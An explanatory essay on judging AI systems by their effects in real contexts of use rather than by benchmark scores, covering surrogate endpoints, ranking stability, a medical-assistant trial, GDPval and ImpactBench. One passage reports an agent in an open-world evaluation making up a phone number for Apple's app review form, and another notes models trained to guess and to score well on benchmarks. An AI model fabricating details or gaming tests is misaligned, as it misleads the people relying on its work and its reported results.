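# Judging AI systems by their effects in specific contexts of use

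## What does it mean to judge an AI system by its effects in use?

AI developers usually show how good a model is by its score on a *capability benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare models outside any particular setting. Some researchers would instead judge an AI system in a specific *context of use*, meaning particular people doing a particular task within their own workflow, rules and incentives. They would ask whether the system helps achieve the purpose of the activity in that setting, and whether the people whose situation it changes consider the changes desirable.

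Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, come close to stating both criteria. They ask that an evaluation have "context realism", so that its tasks resemble what people will do with the system, and "human requirement realism", so that its measures reflect what those people need from it. The full proposal also involves asking people whether they like the result, which an evaluator can measure their needs without doing.

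### From a draft note to an impact

In a hypothetical case, a clinic buys an AI assistant that records each consultation and drafts a note for the patient's file, which the doctor corrects and signs. The *AI model* is the trained component that turns speech into a draft. The *AI system* is the product the doctors use, which consists of the model, its screen, the vendor's instructions, the link to the patient records, and safeguards such as a warning when a dose looks wrong.

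The distinction matters because the same weakness in a model can cause different harm in different systems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of invented content. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and a system that can act may pay out the wrong refund.

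The assistant's *output* is the draft note. An *outcome* is what then changes for people in the clinic, such as doctors typing less or the pharmacist calling less often to query a prescription. The *impact* is the part of that change that the system caused. Finding it requires a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened in the same clinic without the system, or with the alternative to it.

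Suppose doctors spent 16 minutes per patient on paperwork before the clinic introduced the assistant and 11 minutes afterwards. The five-minute drop is an outcome. If the clinic also shortened its forms during that period, and the shorter forms alone would have cut the time to 13 minutes, the assistant's impact is a two-minute reduction. If the clinic's real alternative was a human scribe, who would have cut the time to 10 minutes, the assistant adds a minute per patient compared with the scribe.

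Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, build a comparison of this kind into a definition. They call the missing quantity *utility*. Let $\mathbf{C}(u,G,D,t)$ be a list of indicators of how well a person $u$ can pursue a goal $G$ in a deployment context $D$ at time $t$. The utility of a system $y$ is then

$$\mathbf{U}(u,G,y,D,t) = \mathbf{C}_{\text{after}}(u,G,y,D,t) - \mathbf{C}_{\text{before}}(u,G,D,t).$$

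For a doctor, the indicators might be the accuracy of her notes, the minutes she spends on them and how well she can take a history with the assistant switched off. Utility is also a list, with one entry per indicator, so a loss of skill still shows when speed improves. The "before" term can be the doctor's ability before she ever used the system, if the evaluator wants to measure lasting change, or her unassisted ability at the same moment, if the evaluator wants to measure how much the tool helps right now.

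Mondal and Bhardwaj call this difference counterfactual, which overstates what it measures. A comparison with the doctor's ability before she used the system would credit the assistant with all five minutes saved in the invented clinic, including the time saved by shorter forms. A comparison with her unassisted ability at the same moment comes closer to a counterfactual, but it makes the assistant look more useful than it is if using it has eroded her skills.

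The remaining terms belong to the criterion of desirability. *Affected people* are all those whose situation the system changes, including those who never use it, such as the patient on the recording and the specialist who later reads the note. *Perceived desirability* is whether they, when asked, regard an impact as good. A system can easily meet one of the two criteria and fail the other. The assistant might save time and produce accurate notes while patients resent being recorded and tell their doctors less. Or patients might be delighted that the doctor looks at them rather than at a keyboard, while more errors enter their records.

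### Three claims inside the proposal

The proposal contains three ideas, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

One claim about evidence is that the clinic can learn more about whether the assistant does good there from a study of its impact than from a benchmark score. This is an empirical claim and could be false. If scores on some benchmark reliably predicted the minutes saved and the errors caught, the clinic could skip the study. A careless study, such as a bare before-and-after comparison, may also mislead more than a careful benchmark. The claim doesn't define what counts as good, so a health economist who counts hospital admissions and never asks a patient's opinion can accept it in full.

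The claim about goals is that the *contextual goal*, meaning what an activity in a given context is meant to achieve, defines good performance, so there is no standard of good note-taking apart from what the notes are for. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) similarly describes a procedure in which the people in a setting specify what success and harm mean there before anyone picks a metric.

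Yet evaluators can judge a system against local goals without studying its effects in use. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) calls for replacing general metrics in deployment decisions with benchmarks that customers generate themselves from constraints described by experts in the field. It also objects that human preferences are expensive to gather and difficult to replicate. Under this approach, the clinic would set its own standard, but it would still test the system in simulation, and patients would have no say in the result.

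A further claim is that affected people have the authority to judge whether an impact is good. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) want wider participation in setting the goals of AI, and they would accept the benefit of human beings as an overarching goal if the field must have one. One reason they give for participation is that outsiders are a good source of information because they notice problems that experts did not anticipate. Someone who thinks that experts should decide can accept this reason. Their other reason, the only one that bears on authority, is that decisions about technology need to be justified to the people who live with them, and they write of accountability to participants as "rights-holders".

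A patient can claim this authority while rejecting the clinic's goals. For example, she may think that more appointments per day is a poor aim. A panel of patients could even exercise this authority using only benchmark scores.

The claims are logically independent, but in practice anyone who wants a single ranking of systems has to ask who has the authority to decide how much each measure counts. The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) scores models on behaviour that bears on human flourishing, across several component benchmarks. One model, GLM-5.2, came near the bottom when the evaluators pooled the positive measures but did best on the positive measures of creativity support. Giving each component equal weight changed parts of the ranking. Mondal and Bhardwaj also have to choose weights when they reduce their list of indicators to one number. Because they think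 "aggregation is itself a form of concealment", they treat that number as a way of reporting results and leave it out of their definition of utility.

### Where the idea comes from

The proposal goes back to a paper about office software. In *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*, Ackerman (2000) looked back on a decade of computer-supported cooperative work, the field that studies how groups work together through computers. He identified a "social–technical gap", meaning that designers know a good deal about what groups need socially from their software but cannot build software that fully meets those needs.

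Ackerman's main example was a planned privacy standard for the web. Users would state their preferences, and the browser would compare them with each site's declared practices. He imagined hiding his home telephone number from all students, then wanting to give it to one prized honours student for a consultation. People make exceptions like this all day without much thought. Software requires them to sort everyone into categories in advance and switch categories explicitly, which leaves no room for the usual ambiguity about roles. Ackerman thought this gap was inherent, rather than the fault of designers who failed to understand social life. He saw a persistent tension between systems that are "technically working" and systems that are "organizationally workable".

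Ackerman wrote about what designers can build. Liao and Xiao applied the gap he described to evaluation, because a few general-purpose models now power many applications and somebody must find out how well each model meets human needs in each use. They also adopted his remedy, a workable partial solution with its limits stated openly. They see an evaluation method as a *proxy*, an easier measure used in place of the outcome that matters, and think its author should tell readers what the proxy misses.

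Safety researchers reached a similar position. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from the safety engineering lesson that testing each component separately does not show that a complex system is safe, because people and machinery interact. The paper sorts evaluations into three layers by what the evaluator examines.

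- *Capability*: the AI system and its technical parts. How often does the clinic's assistant omit a drug or invent a symptom?
- *Human interaction*: people using the system. Does a tired doctor catch the invented symptom before she signs?
- *Systemic impact*: the institutions, economy and environment around it. Do doctors elsewhere come to trust the files less, or to trust them too much?

Each layer adds context, but evaluators can work on all of them at once and in any order. Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient", because whether a false statement deceives anybody depends on who reads it, where, and with what warning attached. They also collected every evaluation of social and ethical risk from generative systems that they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. That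 count is now three years old. The framework also has a narrower scope than the present proposal. It includes usability in the human-interaction layer, but it is meant to assess risks of harm, and a harmless assistant may still be of no use to the clinic.

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) widened the question from harm to consequences of every kind. In their classification, first-order effects are immediate outputs, second-order effects are the longer-term impacts that may follow deployment, and third-order effects are the broader changes that come from AI's role in society. They then ask which methods can assess each kind of effect.

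| Approach | Effects within reach | Example of a question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | First-order | How often does the system give the most accurate answer? |
| Testing and evaluation | First- and second-order | Do users get any value from its summaries? |
| Verification and validation | First- and second-order | Does it classify material as the vendor claims? |
| Programme evaluation | Second- and third-order | Do AI assistants improve the quality of work? |

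Schwartz and colleagues particularly recommend field testing and red teaming for studying second-order effects. In field testing, hundreds or thousands of people use a system in several sessions over days or weeks, while evaluators record what users do with its answers. In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail. Field tests can then show whether the same failures also occur in ordinary use.

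*Reality Check* is a position paper that proposes an agenda but reports no trial of its own. The field tests it describes take place in a protected sandbox, which resembles a real clinic more than a benchmark does but does not fully reproduce one. The paper concedes that contextual work has a reputation for being slow and expensive, that no infrastructure for it exists, and that feedback from thousands of testers does not automatically add up to knowledge about society.

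### Who holds the proposal, and who relies on benchmarks

Reva Schwartz, the first author of *Reality Check*, also co-wrote the paper by Holmes and colleagues, which came out of the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University. Of the current versions, theirs comes closest to combining all three claims. They want evidence from the setting, define success according to the setting, and want to consult the people whom the choice of criteria may empower or disadvantage. But they don't give those people authority over the decision to deploy, which they leave with the organisation. Mondal and Bhardwaj, at the University of Maryland, put the most emphasis on evidence, especially about what people can do after months of using a system.

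Others hold part of this view. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that, at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, directors of an international network of government evaluators stressed the need to fit evaluations to a system's domain, use and audience. The institute's own advice is to treat public benchmarks as a starting point and to use realistic test conditions and thresholds suited to the purpose, but it gives affected people no deciding role. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a related proposal in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, objecting that the dominant style of evaluation focuses on superhuman performance by systems working alone.

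Benchmarks are still the default way to evaluate AI systems. Schwartz and colleagues note that benchmark results inform how AI systems are designed, purchased and overseen. Benchmarks are cheap to run, often with free software, and they test every model on the same tasks. Organisations that adopt AI often have no evaluation staff, as Holmes and colleagues observe, so they use whatever tools are available.

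Testing general capability can also be defended on principle, as a way to measure language, reasoning and other cognitive abilities in a model much as standardised tests measure them in people. Liao and Xiao answer that educational researchers validate such tests by how well they predict a person's later success, so the analogy supports judging models by their results in use. They accept evaluations that need few resources in early academic work on a new algorithm, but consider them irresponsible as the only check on a system that an organisation is about to make widely available.

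People who work with benchmarks seem to trust them less than this dispute might suggest. In the interviews behind *More than Marketing?* (2024), every participant used scores to compare models, but few read a score as an absolute sign of quality. A better score was enough to count as success in research, but not for products. One interviewee had never seen anyone launch a product, or decline to launch one, because of a benchmark. Another attributed the gap between scores and use to testing a model before it has users, when "it's impossible to know how people are going to use" it.

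## What do benchmark scores tell us about results in use?

A benchmark score can be good evidence about which of two models will do better on a similar test but poor evidence about how much anyone will gain from using either. Critics and defenders of benchmarks are often arguing about different predictions. Critics mostly ask whether a score predicts what will happen in a clinic or an office, while defenders have mostly shown that results on one test predict results on another.

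### Why a dataset cannot capture general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) take the title of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary (one is the Carrot Room), and the last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. They argue that offering a benchmark as a measure of general "visual understanding" or "language understanding" repeats the museum's mistake. Every dataset is finite and reflects the choices of someone in a particular place and time, and adding more data would not change that.

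Their two main cases are ImageNet and GLUE. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image-recognition models. Its creators took the categories from twelve branches of WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had built for another purpose. The categories range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and about 1% from China. Hindi search terms would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices.

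GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of English reading tasks. Its creators gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. That left eight or nine tasks, all about single sentences or pairs of sentences. The tasks barely cover pragmatics, which is how people mean more than they literally say.

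A benchmark can be valid even though its dataset is finite. A pollster who knows who the voters are can learn about millions of them from a random sample of a thousand. Raji and colleagues' more serious criticism is that nobody has a list of the tasks that make up language understanding, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them. They describe the data that benchmark creators actually collect as "samples of convenience".

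Raji and colleagues contrast this with an older practice, the Common Task Framework, which took hold in speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s. Organisers published training data, competitors built systems, and a referee scored the entries. The task was narrow enough that people could check whether the test resembled the job. Raji and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for concrete tasks of this kind and want them to return to such tasks. They object to claims like Microsoft's that a high score on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, marks "an important milestone toward general AI".

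Many more benchmarks for language models have appeared since then, and their creators often still don't clearly define the *construct*, the property a benchmark claims to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. According to the summary in the *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, 21.7% gave no definition of what they claimed to measure, and only 16.0% included any statistical testing. Nearly every paper had some weakness in construct validity, the match between the test and the property. The review assessed how carefully people build benchmarks but did not study models in use, so it doesn't show whether careless benchmarks predict results any worse than careful ones.

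### Six assumptions between a score and a use

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) sets out what a buyer must believe before treating accuracy as a sign that a model suits her purpose. It compares "Is this a good model?" with "Is this a good glass?", where the answer depends on whether the glass is for a toddler's drink or for wine served to one's boss.

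Researchers rarely evaluate models with a use in mind. Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 tested it on data drawn from the same source as its training data. Only 26 reported error bars or anything similar, and none included a fairness analysis. This kind of evaluation makes sense for finding out which learning method works best, but it is a poor fit for somebody deciding whether to install the resulting model.

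They write the steps from the buyer's question to an accuracy score as a series of approximations. $X$ stands for the inputs, $Y$ for the correct answers and $\hat{Y}$ for the model's predictions. Lowercase letters stand for single cases, and primes mark the test data.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Understand}(\text{Model}+\text{Ecosystem}) &\approx \text{Utility}(\text{Model}+\text{Ecosystem})\\
&\approx \text{Utility}(\hat{Y},X,Y)\\
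&\approx \text{Utility}(\hat{Y},Y)\\
&\approx \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Utility}(\hat{y},y)\right]\\
&\approx P(\hat{y}=y)\\
&\approx P(\hat{y}'=y')
\end{aligned}$$

The notation is deliberately loose, and each step leaves something out. Suppose a clinic wants a model that reads patients' messages and flags the urgent ones. The six steps follow in order.

1. *Only consequences matter.* The clinic stops asking whether patients agreed to let a developer train on their old messages, or whether the developer paid its data workers fairly.
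2. *The setting reduces to inputs and correct answers.* The evaluator ignores what the nurse does with a flag, and ignores patients who learn to write "chest pain" to get a faster reply. She also assumes that each message has one correct label, although two doctors may disagree about what is urgent.
3. *The input no longer matters once the model has made its prediction.* The evaluator cannot see that most of the missed messages came from people writing in a second language. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a vision system that overlooks a pedestrian, which is far more serious if the pedestrian is crossing the road than if he is on the pavement.
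4. *A single number can hold every effect, and the evaluator can average it across people.* The nurse's saved minutes and a patient's distress go onto one scale. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a paper on criminal justice that measured the cost of detaining someone "in units of crime prevented".
5. *All failures are equally bad.* Missing a heart attack counts the same as calling back a patient with a cold.
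6. *The test data resemble the data in use.* The clinic assumes that last summer's messages are a good guide to a winter with a flu epidemic.

More sophisticated evaluations usually drop one or two of these assumptions and keep the others. For example, a robustness test may address the last assumption by using data from a new source, but still report plain accuracy. Hutchinson and colleagues accept that evaluators may not be able to avoid every assumption, and ask them to state the ones they make.

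The list also applies to judging systems by their effects in use. A perfect study of the clinic's waiting times and missed emergencies would still rest on the assumption that only consequences matter, and would not examine how the developer got the training data. Asking affected people whether they approve might raise the issue, but only if they know about it.

### When the less accurate model is better

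The fifth assumption can reverse a decision by itself. Imagine 1,000 messages, of which 100 are urgent, and two models with the following results.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages missed | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1 | 810 | 260 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 5 | 90 | 310 |

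In an ordinary clinic, a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary call, so model B is better even though it makes more mistakes. Model A would be better where each flag sends out an ambulance crew and a doctor reads all the unflagged messages within the hour anyway. If a miss is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, the two models are equally good when $40c + 10 = 10c + 60$, which gives $c = 5/3$. Accuracy weights the two errors equally ($c = 1$), whatever the setting.

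Switching to another standard metric does not solve the problem. On the F1 score, which researchers often prefer when one category is rare, model B scores 0.72 and model A 0.71. But as Hutchinson and colleagues point out, F1 also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so B would still score higher in the setting where A is better.

The sixth assumption matters here too. Suppose only 10 of every 1,000 messages in the real clinic are urgent, and each model makes each kind of error at the same rate as before. Model A then misses 4 urgent messages and raises 11 false alarms, while model B misses 1 and raises 66. Weighting a miss at 20 and a false alarm at 1 gives totals of 91 for model A and 86 for model B, so model B's large advantage almost disappears.

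Results also depend on how staff respond to the flags. In the original test, two in five of model B's flags were false. If nurses tire of false alarms and ignore a third of B's flags, they will overlook 30 of the 90 emergencies it caught. Together with the 10 it missed, that makes 40, the same as with model A.

A clinic could do most of this arithmetic from a benchmark that reported the two kinds of error separately. The example is therefore a stronger argument against single scores than against testing models outside the clinic. But the clinic has to judge from its own experience how serious each kind of error is and what proportion of messages are urgent, and it has to watch its nurses to learn how they respond to false alarms.

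### Do rankings hold up where scores do not?

The best scientific defence of benchmarks comes from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he lists the usual complaints about them and writes, "All of this is true." Yet competition on benchmarks did produce better models for many years. Hardt's explanation is that the order of the models mostly stays the same from one dataset to another, even though their scores change. On this view, benchmarks are good for learning which model is better, though bad for learning a model's error rate.

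Image recognition provides strong evidence that the ranking of models can hold on new data even when accuracy falls. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports tests of models on new photographs, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy on the main new set fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed. On an easier selection of the new photographs, the top thirteen models lost at most one point each, and none moved more than one place. Hardt also describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When researchers trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

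*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which examines what kinds of inference a benchmark can support, similarly concludes that ImageNet scores are an unreliable guide to a model's error rate on other photographs but a much safer guide to which model will do better on them.

Hardt recognises that language models are a harder case. The ImageNet models all learned from the same photographs, but language models learn from huge, mostly undisclosed collections of text, so one model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another. Hardt compares them to two students, the weaker of whom has crammed for the exam. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes giving AI systems tests designed for humans, accepts his claim about rankings only for models trained on the same data.

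Combining many tasks in one benchmark makes rankings less stable. Hardt likens this to an election in which each task votes on the models. Voting theorists have shown that no method of combining rankings has every desirable property. In practice, adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark can change the order of the top models.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested a remedy on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before each test they gave every model the same training for that task, so that no model had an advantage in preparation. Without this step, the ranking on one benchmark was a poor guide to the ranking on another. With it, the rankings largely agreed. The whole table of scores then came close to what mathematicians call rank one, which means that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ is roughly a product,

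$$s_{mb} \approx a_m \, w_b,$$

with one number for the model and one for the benchmark.

This partly answers Raji and colleagues. They are right that nobody has drawn a fair sample of tasks, but if models differ mainly in one number, almost any sample will reveal it. However, a benchmark that mainly measures this common strength may tell us little about the property in its title. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, point to evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A developer could then present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

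Other work suggests that scores are quite predictable even without equal training. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, a method that estimates a model's missing scores from the available ones. In tests on known scores that had been hidden, its predictions put pairs of models in the right order 92.1% of the time when the true gap was at least five points, and 88.0% of the time at two points. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues less than it seems to, because BenchPress can combine information from many benchmarks and the 92.1% figure leaves out close comparisons, where a buyer is most likely to need help.

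Rankings can also depend on details that no user would care about. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its model rankings with those of HELM, a large evaluation suite from Stanford University. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where the model had to write an answer that exactly matched a label. The correlation was probably lower on those four because HELM showed models worked examples of the format and the paper's tests did not. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so these correlations are rough.

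All of this evidence compares tests with other tests. It gives a clinic some reason to expect that a much higher-scoring model will also be better at an untested task. But if the evaluators rank by accuracy, model A could beat model B on every dataset and still be the worse choice for the clinic. A ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough to use. Equal training mostly shows which model has the most potential, which helps a hospital that plans to train the model further on its own records. It is less useful to a clinic that buys a finished product, because the clinic gets the model as it is, including the effects of any training it had for the tests.

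Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports Hardt's view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but that researchers can fix them.

### What happens when people use the models

Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a trial in which language models performed well on their own but people using them did not. For *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), they recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and gave them written medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had prepared. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do next, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally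 would.

Given the scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People working with the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in less than 44.2%.

The transcripts suggest that information got lost in both directions. People often left out symptoms the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two out of three conversations, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and many users did not pick out the right one. Spreading information over several messages may have contributed to the problem. ImpactBench cites an experiment in which 15 leading models did about 39% worse on six text-generation tasks when they received the same instructions over several messages instead of all at once.

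The Oxford researchers also tested two cheaper substitutes for real users. The models' scores on medical exam questions matching the scenarios poorly predicted how well people did with the models. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly resembled the participants' own.

The trial shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a good result. A better score might still make a difference, since a trial of only three models could hardly detect a relationship between score and outcome. The participants were also only imagining an illness, and the models date from 2024. A newer model that asks about missing symptoms might do much better with the same people, but we couldn't tell from its exam scores.

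The best evidence that users benefit from progress in models comes from two experiments by the economist Ali Merali. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), he had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with the help of one of 13 language models, which differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build them. For every tenfold increase in compute, translators finished 12.3% faster, received grades 0.18 standard deviations higher, and earned 16.1% more per minute. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2025), he ran a similar experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%, though the gains were smaller on tasks in which the model had to use tools over several steps.

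Merali predicted productivity from compute and release date, not from benchmark scores. Scores also rise with compute and over time, so his results make it likely that a model with much higher scores will save professionals more time. The results are weaker evidence about two models from the same year that differ by three points. If the 8% yearly reduction in task time held for three years, tasks would take about 22% less time. Nobody could have calculated that benefit from the rise in test scores over the same period.

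Merali's participants also knew their task better than those in Oxford. A translator has done the task hundreds of times without help and can spot and correct a wrong sentence, whereas a person with a headache and a stiff neck may not know that the stiff neck is worth mentioning. The two sets of results are compatible if a stronger model improves outcomes only when users can ask for the right thing and recognise it when they get it. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and these experiments can't confirm it because they also differed in their tasks, models and measures.

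### When a proxy may stand in for an outcome

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. Doctors want to know whether a drug prevents deaths, but finding out can take years, so trials often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, a proxy such as blood pressure or tumour size.

Improving a surrogate measure can worsen the outcome it stands for, even when the two are correlated. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then gave one of these drugs or a placebo to about 1,500 patients who had all had fewer irregular beats on drug treatment. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63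 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 taking the placebo.

The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a strict test two years earlier in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. If $T$ is the outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment, this means that

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

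The condition is that once we know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment the patient received would not help us predict the outcome. The heart drugs fail this condition because they harmed patients in a way that the count of irregular beats did not reflect.

For a benchmark, the treatment is the choice of model and the surrogate is the model's score. If the score is a valid surrogate, two models with equal scores should lead to equal results in the clinic. Accuracy fails this test in the urgent-message example. A third model that missed 10 emergencies and raised 40 false alarms would be 95% accurate, like model A. But if a miss is weighted 20 and a false alarm 1, the third model's weighted errors would total 240, compared with 810 for model A.

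Very few surrogates could pass Prentice's test exactly. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) set out a more forgiving approach in *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments*. They pool many trials and ask how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Applied to AI, this would require a series of comparisons in which similar people did similar work with different models. For comparison $i$, let $\Delta S_i$ be the difference between the models' scores and $\Delta T_i$ the difference in outcomes. An evaluator would then fit

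$$\Delta T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta S_i + \varepsilon_i$$

and look at how far the points lie from the line. If the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are small and $\alpha$ is close to zero, a buyer can use the score difference to estimate what she would gain by switching models. If the errors are large, a higher score is at best a reason to try the model out. Merali's experiments, with 13 models each, come close to the necessary design, and somebody could repeat his analysis with benchmark scores in place of compute. Three models, as in the Oxford trial, are too few.

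A surrogate measure that works for one class of drugs can fail for another that acts on the body differently, and a validated benchmark would have similar limits. Evidence that it predicts results for translators would not show that it predicts results for patients. Developers can also train models to score well on a benchmark, which can break a relationship between score and outcome that held for earlier models. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, note that a model that always guesses will score higher on multiple-choice medical questions, and that the same habit is harmful when a doctor relies on the model for a decision.

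Not every use of a benchmark needs a trial to support it. A clinic choosing among twenty products can reasonably use scores to discard the ten lowest, since a mistake at that stage does little harm. Scores also need less supporting evidence when little happens between the output and the outcome. For example, when a website publishes machine translations unedited, their accuracy is a close measure of what readers will get.

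### Realistic tasks, open worlds and simulated people

Several newer evaluations are designed to bring the test closer to the outcome. Liao and Xiao's two dimensions, the realism of the context and the realism of the human requirements, help show what each evaluation achieves, because a test can improve on one without improving on the other. Their example is a tool that summarises a person's emails and chats. A standard benchmark compares the tool's output with a reference summary of a news article, which is unrealistic in both respects. Human raters who score summaries for general qualities such as fluency bring the test closer to what people need, but they judge each summary without a particular use in mind. The user needs a summary that covers the important points, is easy to understand and helps her write the next message. A rater can hardly judge whether a summary will help her write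 that message without knowing when and how she will use it.

GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models in a much more realistic context. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, including legal briefs, engineering drawings and care plans. Experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. This also makes the requirements more realistic, because the experts can consider whatever matters in their job. But each task comes with complete instructions and files, so the model never has to find out what a vague client wants. That is roughly how the Oxford researchers tested their models before they added people. GDPval also ends with the comparison, so nobody uses the finished work.

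How people score the same tasks also matters. Kapoor and colleagues observe that GDPval relies on expert graders, but many of the results people quote come from GDPval-AA, in which a language model does the grading. The context is just as realistic, but a machine now judges what people need. OpenAI's own automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% at which the experts agreed with one another. The 71% figure is also a reason for caution, because it means that experts who judge a finished product without using it disagree almost three times in ten.

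Kapoor and colleagues propose going further, with "open-world evaluations". Evaluators give an AI agent, a system that carries out actions by itself, one long and messy task in a real setting. They help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, then read the record of what it did. This is meant to show what is possible under good conditions. Benchmarks can understate this when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a website's check that its visitor is human.

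In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The record of the run also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review form, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

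The context is very realistic, since the app is actually in the store, but human requirements play almost no part, because nobody asked whether any user wanted the app. The evaluation is also a single run. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such evaluations cannot rank models, and that one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They recommend using them to warn institutions early, for example app stores that may soon face large numbers of automated submissions. A clinic that wants to know how often a system will fail in routine use needs many runs without a researcher on hand to help.

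ImpactBench, released in October 2026, focuses on human requirements. It has 809 measures of how a model ought to treat people, drawn from experts and existing benchmarks. Of these, 460 cover desirable behaviour and 349 cover harmful behaviour. In one scenario, a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course presses the model to choose for her. The model passes if it invites her to weigh the options against her own interests. A language model plays the user for up to six turns, and another judges the conversation.

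Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. When outside experts reviewed a sample of conversations, the majority agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. We can probably infer little about everyday use from these rates, since the simulated users were instructed to provoke failures. The project's own experts thought the simulated users applied significant or extreme pressure in about 71% of the conversations they reviewed.

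ImpactBench measures outputs rather than impact, because no person's situation changes in its tests. The context is only as realistic as the simulated user, and simulated patients in the Oxford trial did better than real ones, which is a reason for caution. ImpactBench's experts rated 81.4% of the simulated conversations they sampled as somewhat or very realistic, but a plausible conversation can still be a poor guide to what real people would do next. Experts also set the requirements, but the learner may simply want a recommendation and might be no worse off for getting one.

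Liao and Xiao would have evaluators start from the use and work back to the automatic test. For the tool that summarises messages, researchers would first run a field study to learn which qualities of a summary help people reply. They would then write rating questions about those qualities and check the ratings against the field results. Finally, they would design an automatic score and check it against the ratings. For ImpactBench, this would mean giving real learners models with high and low pass rates, then testing what the learners can do without a model.

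## How is a context of use turned into criteria that can be measured?

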